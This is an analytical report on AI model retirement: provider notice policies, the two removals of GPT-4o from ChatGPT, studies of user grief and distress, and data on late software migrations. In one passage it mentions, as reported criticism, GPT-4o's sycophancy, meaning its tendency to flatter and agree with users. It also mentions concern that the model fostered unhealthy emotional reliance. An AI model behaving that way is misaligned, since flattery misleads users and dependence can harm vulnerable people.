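# Should law regulate how AI providers retire models that users depend on?

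## What happens when an AI model is retired?

An AI company retires a model when it stops offering that model in a given product. The company normally provides a newer model in its place, and people who had built software, research or daily habits around the old one have to switch or do without. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now retire at least one model nearly every month. The law could require companies to warn users, keep the old model running, or deposit a copy with someone else.

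### How people reach a model

A language model consists of weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the software that runs them. Some companies publish the weights of some models ("open weights"), and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model even if the company later retires it. Most of the models at issue here are hosted models, whose weights stay on the computers of the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) or of a cloud company. Users only send requests and get back results. In *When the Model Retires*, a study of open-source applications built on hosted models, Kim (2026) notes that a developer can keep an old version of an ordinary software library but not a retired hosted model.

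People use AI models in two main ways. One is through a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the user takes the default model or picks another from a menu. The other is through the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Each API request has to name a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a dated version such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` that the provider promises not to change while serving it. Other names always refer to the newest version. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so software using that name changed models twice without any change to its code.

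It is less clear when undated model names will stop working. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after the dated snapshot `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` was shut down. In August 2026, the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated name. By November, OpenAI had listed both names with the same shutdown date.

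### From release to the first failed request

*Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running schedule, lists each of the company's models as active, legacy (no more updates), deprecated or retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, went from active to retired in 14 months. Each active model also has a date before which Anthropic does not expect to retire it. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

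Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor to Sonnet 4.5, under 28 September 2026. Two days later Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4.5, which means it announced the model's retirement, set the date for 30 November and named Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. It also notified developers who were using the model. Sonnet 4.5 still worked during the 61-day notice period, when customers were supposed to test the replacement on their own tasks and change the model name in their code. A request to a retired model on Anthropic's API returns a "404" error, the same code a browser shows for a missing web page.

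A retired model's weights still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving them long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". It says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, since every model in service costs money to run.

### Four events that share a name

People say that a model "was retired" about at least four different things.

The first is removal from a chat product. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but that nothing would change in the API for the time being. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task.

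OpenAI decides separately when to remove a model from the API, and it sets a date for each snapshot. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and the August and November 2024 snapshots shut down on 14 January 2027. The date a user loses GPT-4o therefore depends on whether they use ChatGPT or the API, and on which snapshot they use. A model can stay in the API long after it leaves ChatGPT. For example, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and stays in the API until 1 April 2027.

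A silent change, in which the provider replaces the model behind a name without telling users, is harder to spot. Google came close to this in May 2025, when it began answering requests for the 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the 6 May version. Google recorded the switch in its release notes, but a developer who had specified the March version in their code to keep the model fixed, and who did not read the notes, would have had no error message to alert them. Google has since made rerouting a normal way to retire a model, keeping the old name working but sending its requests to a newer model.

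The last event is the shutdown of a whole service. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down its video model Sora 2 and the API that served it. It listed no recommended replacement.

The same model can also have different retirement dates depending on who sells it. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude on Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud, and neither is bound by Anthropic's dates. Dates can also differ between Google's own products. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user reported finding a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google's cloud platform for businesses but none in the Gemini API. A legal duty covering a model's retirement would have to specify which of these products it applied to.

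### What the providers promise and what they have done

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those tuned for coding. It may retire previews with "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks". A safety exception lets OpenAI shorten any of these periods where "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model and states no exception.

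Google instead publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for generally available models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to Kim's summary of the policy. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as retiring "not before October 16, 2026". An earliest date guarantees a minimum period of service but leaves open how much warning customers will get before the shutdown, which they need to know to plan a move.

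The table lists these promises alongside recent cases. The dates come from the OpenAI and Anthropic schedules and from Google's release notes. Google's notes for November and December come from the copies in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Model and product | Announced | Ends | Notice | Promised minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3, API | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
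| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, API | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 Jan 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 15 days | API minimums do not apply |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, API | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, API | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 days | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, API | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | none | earliest date only |
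| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 days | earliest date only |
| Gemini 4 Argon, API | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 14 days | earliest date only |

Anthropic has kept its promise of minimum notice before retiring a model, but it now usually gives little more than that minimum. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days for every deprecated model with a retirement date. Claude Mythos Preview, which it deprecated in June 2026, still has no date.

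OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 the full six months' notice, but it is giving GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three. Neither of those two is a preview, and neither appears to be a specialised variant. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason and does not invoke the safety exception. In the title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster complains of a shutdown "without required notice".

Google gives the shortest warnings. On 18 September 2026 it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users but described them as "not deprecated" and available "until further notice". It gave notice 45 days later that it would retire two of the three. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's price. Some requests need code changes because the newer model does not accept the same settings. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October and will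 be retired after nine weeks. Its replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, costs the same per token (the fragment of text by which providers bill), but Google warns that it can use more tokens on a hard task and so cost more and take longer. The release notes contain no advance warning of Gemini 3.7 Flash's retirement. Rerouting requests keeps most of the affected software running, but it also hides the change from anyone who needed the original model.

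Part of Google's promise is contractual. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers of its business platform to the "Discontinuation of Services" section of the terms of service, which sets a minimum notice period, but only for the services listed there. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their notice periods in developer documentation, and neither presents them there as contract terms. They are best read as policy, which can change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's three-month class did not mention image models, and GPT Image 1.5 was partway through a six-month notice period. By November, OpenAI had added image models to the three-month class, given GPT Image 2 three months' notice, and dropped a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety forces an early retirement.

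### Who depends on a particular model

Ordinary chat users rely on a model for its style and for routines they have worked out with it, but they have no contract for a particular model and no technical way to keep one. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, then restored it after some paying subscribers told the company they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation".

Companion users, who treat the model as a friend or partner, rely on its personality, so a more capable model may not be an adequate replacement for them. Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement in February, OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users used the model daily. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was roughly 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily ChatGPT users. That figure includes people who used GPT-4o for purposes other than companionship.

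Software companies rely on the model's name continuing to work, and on the outputs, speed and price they designed their product around. Many get the model through an intermediary, which then decides when they lose it. In the support thread *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, staff at Retell AI, which sells automated phone agents, said they had moved customers off Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 May 2026 because Google planned to shut it down on 17 June. Google then postponed the shutdown, but the customers had already lost the model. The staff warned them that they might need to adjust instructions written for it.

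Some businesses need a replacement model that meets legal or contractual requirements as well as doing the job. The developer of a family wellness application explained in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that all processing had to stay in Canada, but the newer models Google recommended ran only on global, American or European endpoints. Google Cloud began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on 9 November 2026. Before then, longer notice would not have helped this developer, because there was no suitable model to move to.

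Researchers need the identical model because switching models changes the experiment. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. Students have the same need and fewer resources. In July 2026, Google's API began rejecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash about three months before the listed shutdown date. One user who reported this in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* had based a bachelor's thesis on the model. Service returned while the thread was still active, so the early cutoff was probably a mistake.

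### Three possible duties

A notice duty would require the provider to announce a retirement a fixed time in advance and to tell the people affected. The provider could still retire any model. The duty would turn something like the existing policies into law. Its drafters would have to decide how long the notice period should be, whether rerouting and removal from a chat product count as retirement, and how broad a safety exception to allow.

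A continued-access duty would require the provider to keep serving the old model for some period or to some users, such as existing customers or researchers. OpenAI already does this voluntarily in limited ways. It offers some developers paid dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains how an administrator can switch on certain older models for a transition period. A law could make such arrangements standard, set their price or fix their length. Unlike a duty to give notice, a continued-access duty would require the provider to keep computers and staff committed to a model it wanted to drop.

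Escrow would require the provider to deposit the model with a third party, which would release it only if agreed events occurred, such as the provider's bankruptcy or the end of all public access. The deposit would have to include both the weights and the software needed to run them. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is not escrow, because Anthropic keeps them itself and alone decides whether anyone will use them again.

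## What did ChatGPT users lose when GPT-4o was retired?

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of people losing a model they wanted to keep. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT twice, first with no notice and then with 15 days' notice, and several researchers have studied the reaction. Their work shows fairly clearly what the most committed users said they had lost. There is much less evidence on how many people were harmed, or for how long.

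### Two removals in six months

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. No model had been the default for longer, leaving aside the original ChatGPT model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI gave "no deprecation period at all", as the programmer Willison (2025) wrote on his blog. Once an account received GPT-5, its old GPT-4o chats opened in the new model.

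Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August he announced that all paying users had the model back, and said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever deprecated the model.

Paying users did not get quite the same service back. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional. People who used GPT-4o as a companion could therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it. The change was nearly silent, though OpenAI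 had announced the router in general terms. A law that defined retirement as removing a model from a menu would not cover this switching.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January. It said it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their support for creative work, and that users could now adjust how warm ChatGPT sounded. Its other reasons were that most people had already switched to GPT-5.2 and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the popular ones. It did not give safety as a reason, although GPT-4o had by then drawn criticism and lawsuits over its sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree with users).

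OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users a day probably understates how many people cared about the model. It leaves out people who used GPT-4o weekly rather than daily. If the figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. The router may also have driven some people away before OpenAI counted users.

Fifteen days is hardly "plenty of notice", especially when OpenAI promises developers six months for a generally available model. In OpenAI's defence, users had known since August that the model's return might be temporary, and they got six more months with it. But they did not know in advance how long they would have it, so they could not plan around the retirement date.

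After the retirement, OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, so users kept their transcripts but could not continue them with GPT-4o. Four days later, on 17 February, OpenAI also removed the version used in ChatGPT, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, from the API, so users could not keep that version by moving there. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* covered that shutdown, but its headline is too broad, because older dated snapshots stayed available. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements in the ChatGPT version to a dated model, but Wu found that the newest snapshot as of August 2026 was still the one from November 2024.

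On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the remaining snapshots and the versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples).

### What the protesters asked for

Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the #keep4o hashtag made between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu wrote categories and rules for applying them, then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to interpret, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and 48% made a specific demand.

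Each post could count towards up to two reasons. Of the posts that gave any, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, the most common reason. Posts also cited its style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%), the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%) and wider public values (25%). Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together.

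The demands were as follows. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could make several demands.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability: disclose and explain changes, respond to users | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, such as routing | 21% |
| Let users control which model they use | 20% |
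| Fair transition: notice, time to move, an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, including published weights | 3.5% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

A duty to provide continued access would meet the second demand, and a duty to give notice would meet part of the fifth. The most common demand was for an explanation. A rule that only required providers to announce a retirement date would not meet that demand, but a notice rule could also require them to state their reasons and describe how the replacement differs.

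The low figures for transition and preservation are weak evidence against those remedies, because people who still hope to reverse a decision have little reason to ask for a smoother version of it, and few users will have thought about how to archive a model. The share of posts that were mainly about alternatives or ways to move, only 2.3%, is perhaps more informative. The protesters mostly wanted GPT-4o itself, so a longer notice period would not have given them what they asked for.

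These numbers describe a campaign rather than GPT-4o's users as a whole. People who accepted the change, or grieved privately, had no reason to use the hashtag. The average account posted about ten times, so a few very active people may have influenced the percentages.

The coding is also provisional. Wu has so far tested only the coding of reasons, not of demands, using a sample of 200 posts that five language models and one person coded separately. For the six main reasons, agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Better coding probably wouldn't erase the gap between 46% and 3.5%, but it might erase the gap between 46% and 42%.

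### Losing a tool, a companion and a choice

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first removal through 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read the posts and found signs of attachment to GPT-4o as a companion in about 27% of them and signs of dependence on it for work in about 13%. About 6% showed both, and 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories.

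For the first group, the model's identity was part of the loss. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting "a chance to say goodbye", which even a few days' notice would have allowed. In the second group, a creative professional described losing the model without warning as "a huge blow to business". That user had built a workflow around GPT-4o's behavior and had to start again with a model that behaved differently.

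Lai also tested whether the way OpenAI removed the model affected the protest. Using lists of words and phrases to classify posts, Lai found that 28% of those that complained of losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The two groups did not differ clearly in their use of the language of grief and betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective demand for rights.

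This is plausible, but the test is not strong. Lai counts talk of choice and consent as rights language, so we should expect some overlap with complaints about lost choice. The most striking result, that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" also used rights language, is based on 31 posts. And because OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice or a way to keep it, researchers cannot use posts from that week to separate the effect of losing the model from the effect of losing it suddenly.

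### Was the replacement colder?

Many users said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o and two later models 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times per model and had an AI system score all 2,100 replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

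The newer GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting danger. In a scenario about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was slightly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional.

The result counts against the broad claim that newer models are unsympathetic, but it provides little evidence about the more specific loss that users described. The scripted messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, so no rapport could develop, and the test used API models rather than ChatGPT with a user's own history. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that OpenAI offered paying users in February. Average scores were so close to the top of the scale that the judge may have had little room to register a difference in warmth. Even if both models are equally kind, a user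 can miss GPT-4o without being mistaken about the newer one.

### What happens to people when a companion changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of distress. It lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used as a companion. These include the August removal of GPT-4o, the closure of the companion app Soulmate, and the decision by Replika, another companion app, to end erotic role-play.

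The researchers had enough Reddit data to measure the reaction to 19 of these events. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums devoted to the products, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it. Software checked each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers then estimated how each forum would have looked if its earlier trend had continued, using three other forums (on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa) to account for wider changes in online discussion.

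When an average disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds rose by 6% for stress and by 11.5% for suicidal expression, though the range of plausible values for suicidal expression includes a slight fall. Stress then eased a little each day. The rise in suicidal expression was much larger when a company took away something users needed to carry on the relationship, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, than when it only made the companion less pleasant to use.

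Do and colleagues also found that loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund. Companies offered any such help in only 8 of the 30 events. The results for advance warning were weaker. Poor communication made no clear difference to users' immediate reactions, although signs of depression seemed to build up faster afterwards.

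That is not good evidence against a notice rule. The researchers rated communication only as adequate or inadequate, and they counted Soulmate's warning of about a week as adequate, so their data cannot be used to compare two months' notice with one week's. They also cite an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. The experiment supports some warning over none, but it tested a single interaction rather than a relationship of many months.

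The estimates of distress may be too high. The list included an event only if there was a record of users reacting badly, unless users had lost the companion entirely. The measure also tracks forums rather than individual people, so it would rise if distressed users posted more or new ones joined, even if nobody's health had changed. The software relies on words and short phrases, and people in these forums often describe a model's "death", so it may have counted some mourning for the AI as suicidal expression.

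A smaller study helps explain why some people recover faster than others. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 Reddit posts about the end of a relationship with an AI companion. Users who gave the companion a name and spoke of it as a partner or friend tended to express the most grief. Those who thought the loss was reversible often tried repeatedly to rebuild the companion from old chats. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Users who saw the ending as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

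If that pattern holds for GPT-4o, the way OpenAI restored it may have made matters worse for some people. OpenAI brought the model back after users protested in August, and Altman then tied its future to how much people used it. Both gave users reason to believe they could save it. If OpenAI had announced a fixed end date when it restored the model, users would have had the same six months without that hope. This is an inference from a pattern in Reddit posts, and nobody has tested it.

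None of this research can establish lasting harm. Lai covered nine days, and Do and colleagues covered only the first two weeks after each event. Wu followed the campaign for eight months but recorded users' arguments, not their wellbeing. Comparisons with forums on films and Alexa help to rule out a general change in mood online, but they do not show how attached users would have fared if they had kept their companion. Some might have become lonelier anyway, and others might have got better.

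It is reasonable to believe that losing GPT-4o caused short-term distress, sometimes severe, but it is not known whether many people were worse off a year later. Finding out would take a study that measured the same people's health before a retirement and for months afterward, and compared them with similar people whose model stayed in service.

### Does the attachment deserve protection?

People who accept all of this evidence still disagree about what the law should do with it. Some think the loss deserves protection because users spent months putting effort into the model and confiding in it, while the provider encouraged them to rely on it and alone could withdraw it. Do and colleagues call this "relational precarity". Lai argues that a company that deliberately builds a companion-like personality takes on obligations about how it retires that personality, and suggests archives, optional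 access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. This view rests on the users' distress, which is real whether or not GPT-4o had feelings.

Others see the grief as a sign of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. On this view, a continued-access duty would make a company keep supplying a model that was hurting its users.

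The critic's argument fails because people protest the loss of good things as well as harmful ones, so the strength of the protest does not show whether GPT-4o was good for its users. If every defence of the model counts as a symptom of dependence, no user could give evidence in its favour. Better evidence of dependence includes the users who knew that rebuilding a companion was hurting them but could not stop. Research on AI companions in general is mixed. Do and colleagues cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness under some conditions, and a long-running experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and less contact with other people.

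*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists two potentially harmful traits that bear on this dispute. One is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", meaning that the company can withdraw the companion, and the other is the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Both are offered as hypotheses, but they show why the dispute is hard to settle, since guaranteeing access would reduce the first problem and aggravate the second.

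The disagreement over whether the attachment is valuable or harmful matters much more for continued access than for notice. Even someone who thinks it is harmful should want users to have time to prepare, since a sudden break appears to be the most distressing way to end it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take roughly this position, saying that ending an AI relationship is often essential but that companies should help users reach a sense of closure and turn towards other people.

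The case for continued access depends on whether attached users do better with the old model or without it, and the long-term study that could show this is missing. The case is easier to make for people who used GPT-4o mainly for work, because concern about emotional dependence hardly applies to them. But they used the same model through the same menu as the companion users, and about a fifth of the attached posts in Lai's sample also described relying on it as a tool. A law that protected only one of these uses would require the provider to find out why each person wanted the model.

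## What happens to software and research built on a retired model?

Many of the people who missed GPT-4o wanted that specific model. Most software developers will accept a different model as long as their product keeps working, but they have to change their code and check the replacement before the old model shuts down. In public software projects, most developers make the change late. Researchers are worse off because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs.

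### Most developers switch late

Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for code changes ("commits") that moved an application off a retired model. The search covered January 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 3,933 cases the model had already shut down, so Kim could compare the dates of the change and the shutdown.

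Developers made 72% of these 3,933 changes after the shutdown. But the automatic matching was unreliable. Two people separately read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. The rest mostly updated documentation or lists of models, moved an application onto the retired model, or just mentioned it. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them. Kim corrected for this, which raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

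In the hand-checked sample, only 40% of the genuine late migrations were repairs to a live product. Another 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Kim's abstract therefore goes too far when it says late migrations came "after the application had started failing". The figures suggest that about a third of all migrations were late repairs to something that had broken, though the true share could be higher because developers do not always record what went wrong.

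Only 27% of the late changes arrived within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. A business with paying customers would rarely leave an important feature broken for that long, so many of these applications probably had few users. However, popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, migrations were late just as often after the first retirement (73% in both cases), although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

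Kim's data covers only projects with public code that eventually migrated and named the old model when they did. Companies with private code and staff who watch for retirement notices may do better than these projects. The data mostly leaves out abandoned applications, which never recover.

### What breaks and what it takes to fix it

Software built on a retired model usually fails visibly, because the provider returns an error and the feature stops. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the failure was silent because the application caught the error and showed the user something that looked like a normal result. One program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Users of such products may act on a wrong answer without knowing that the model has been retired.

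Changing the model's name in the code is sometimes not enough, because the new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. Still, most fixes were small. The amount of work depended on the type of application:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to the model | 78% | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 63 |
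| Searches documents for material to give the model | 8% | 155 |
| Uses a version fine-tuned on the developer's own examples | 2% | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because customers lose their extra training along with the underlying model. The larger figures are uncertain, since only 62 migrations involved fine-tuning. In the hand-checked sample, the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

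Lines of code also don't measure the effort of testing. Many developers seem to have skipped testing, since only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests or an evaluation.

Few developers left the provider that had retired their model. Among the migrations that named a new model, 8% were to another company's model, and a further 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Kim infers that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. The same figure suggests that they also lose few by giving short notice, so they may feel little commercial pressure to lengthen it.

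### Does longer notice work?

Longer notice may reduce late migrations. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice in these cases, while OpenAI had mostly given six months or more.

Kim estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration to the length of notice. The odds are the share of late migrations divided by the share made on time. Google does not publish its announcement dates, so the main calculation leaves Google out. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of notice was -1.36, which means that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 61%.

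If 89% of developers migrate late when they get 60 days' notice, the odds of late migration are 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1. Tripling the notice to 180 days lowers the odds to 8.1 × 3^-1.36, or about 1.8, which means 65% migrate late. At 365 days the odds fall to about 0.69, or 41% late. If this statistical model is right, a law that replaced two months' notice with a year's would more than halve the number of late migrations.

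The individual retirements fit this pattern poorly. The shares below are Kim's figures before the correction for false matches.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
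| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Four of these retirements came with about six months' notice, and their shares of late migrations ranged from 59% to 97%. Across all four, 81% of migrations were late, compared with 85% for the four retirements with 60 to 62 days' notice. That is a gap of 4 percentage points, while the regression predicts about 24. The comparison is rough. Claude Sonnet 4 had been shut down for only about three months when Kim collected the data, so some late migrations were still to come, which would widen the gap. Correcting for false matches raises OpenAI's late share more than Anthropic's, which would narrow it.

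The regression therefore depends heavily on one unusual case, the Assistants API. It was an interface for building assistants rather than a model, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have prompted them to plan ahead. It also shut down on 26 August 2026, only about a month before the data ended. If the usual 27% of late migrations came in that first month, its late share will eventually rise from 14% to about 37%, still much lower than for any other retirement in the table.

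The regression draws on well over a thousand commits, but everyone affected by the same retirement got the same notice, so the useful comparison is between 13 retirements. Across those, Kim found a correlation of -0.53 between notice and lateness. This is suggestive, but a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 6% of the time if notice made no difference (p = 0.06). Also, nearly all the short notices came from Anthropic and all the long ones from OpenAI, so some other difference between their customers might explain the result.

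How firm a shutdown date is may also affect when developers migrate. Google published an earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash about a year ahead, then postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers made a steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. By contrast, fixes jumped to 25 times their earlier weekly rate after three of Anthropic's firm, short deadlines.

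Some developers never see the notice that a model is being retired. A provider may email whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. A longer notice period would not help them, but a warning delivered through the API might.

A year's notice with a firm date probably reduces late migration. There is little sign that extending notice from two months to six would help inattentive developers much. It could do more for attentive developers who need the time for testing, but a count of late migrations does not capture that benefit.

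### Why a better model can be a worse replacement

A new model can have a higher average score and still fail at tasks the old one handled well. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured this by testing OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public questions covering specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

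Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average mathematics score by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17 of the 100 problems and reliably worse on 6. Xu and Wu made nine such comparisons, one for each pair of models on each test. In the six where the average rose, the newer model was still reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. A product that depended on those questions would have got worse after the upgrade, despite the higher average score.

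These percentages don't apply directly to other work. Xu and Wu studied one provider and chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, which leaves more room for change in both directions. The finding that gains and losses occur together is more likely to generalise than the exact rates.

Testing each question once would not have revealed the problem reliably. Across all nine comparisons, when one answer per question was picked at random from each model, 175 answers changed from right to wrong. Only 87 of these changes were on questions where the answers had reliably got worse, and this method missed another 115 such questions. Developers who want to know whether a replacement is safe have to run the same test many times, which takes money and advance notice of the retirement.

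Some of the losses were in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction following under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grading ignored small differences in layout. A human reader might not notice the change, but a program that requires an exact layout may be unable to read the answer.

Prompts written for the old model can also work poorly on the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, it got 28% of the older model's correct judgements wrong with one prompt, but only 11.5% with another. Smaller losses can still delay a product. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the prompts for Tursio, a business search tool, were fully stable on GPT-4-32k but passed 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5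 Preview. The failures broke the company's automated software release process.

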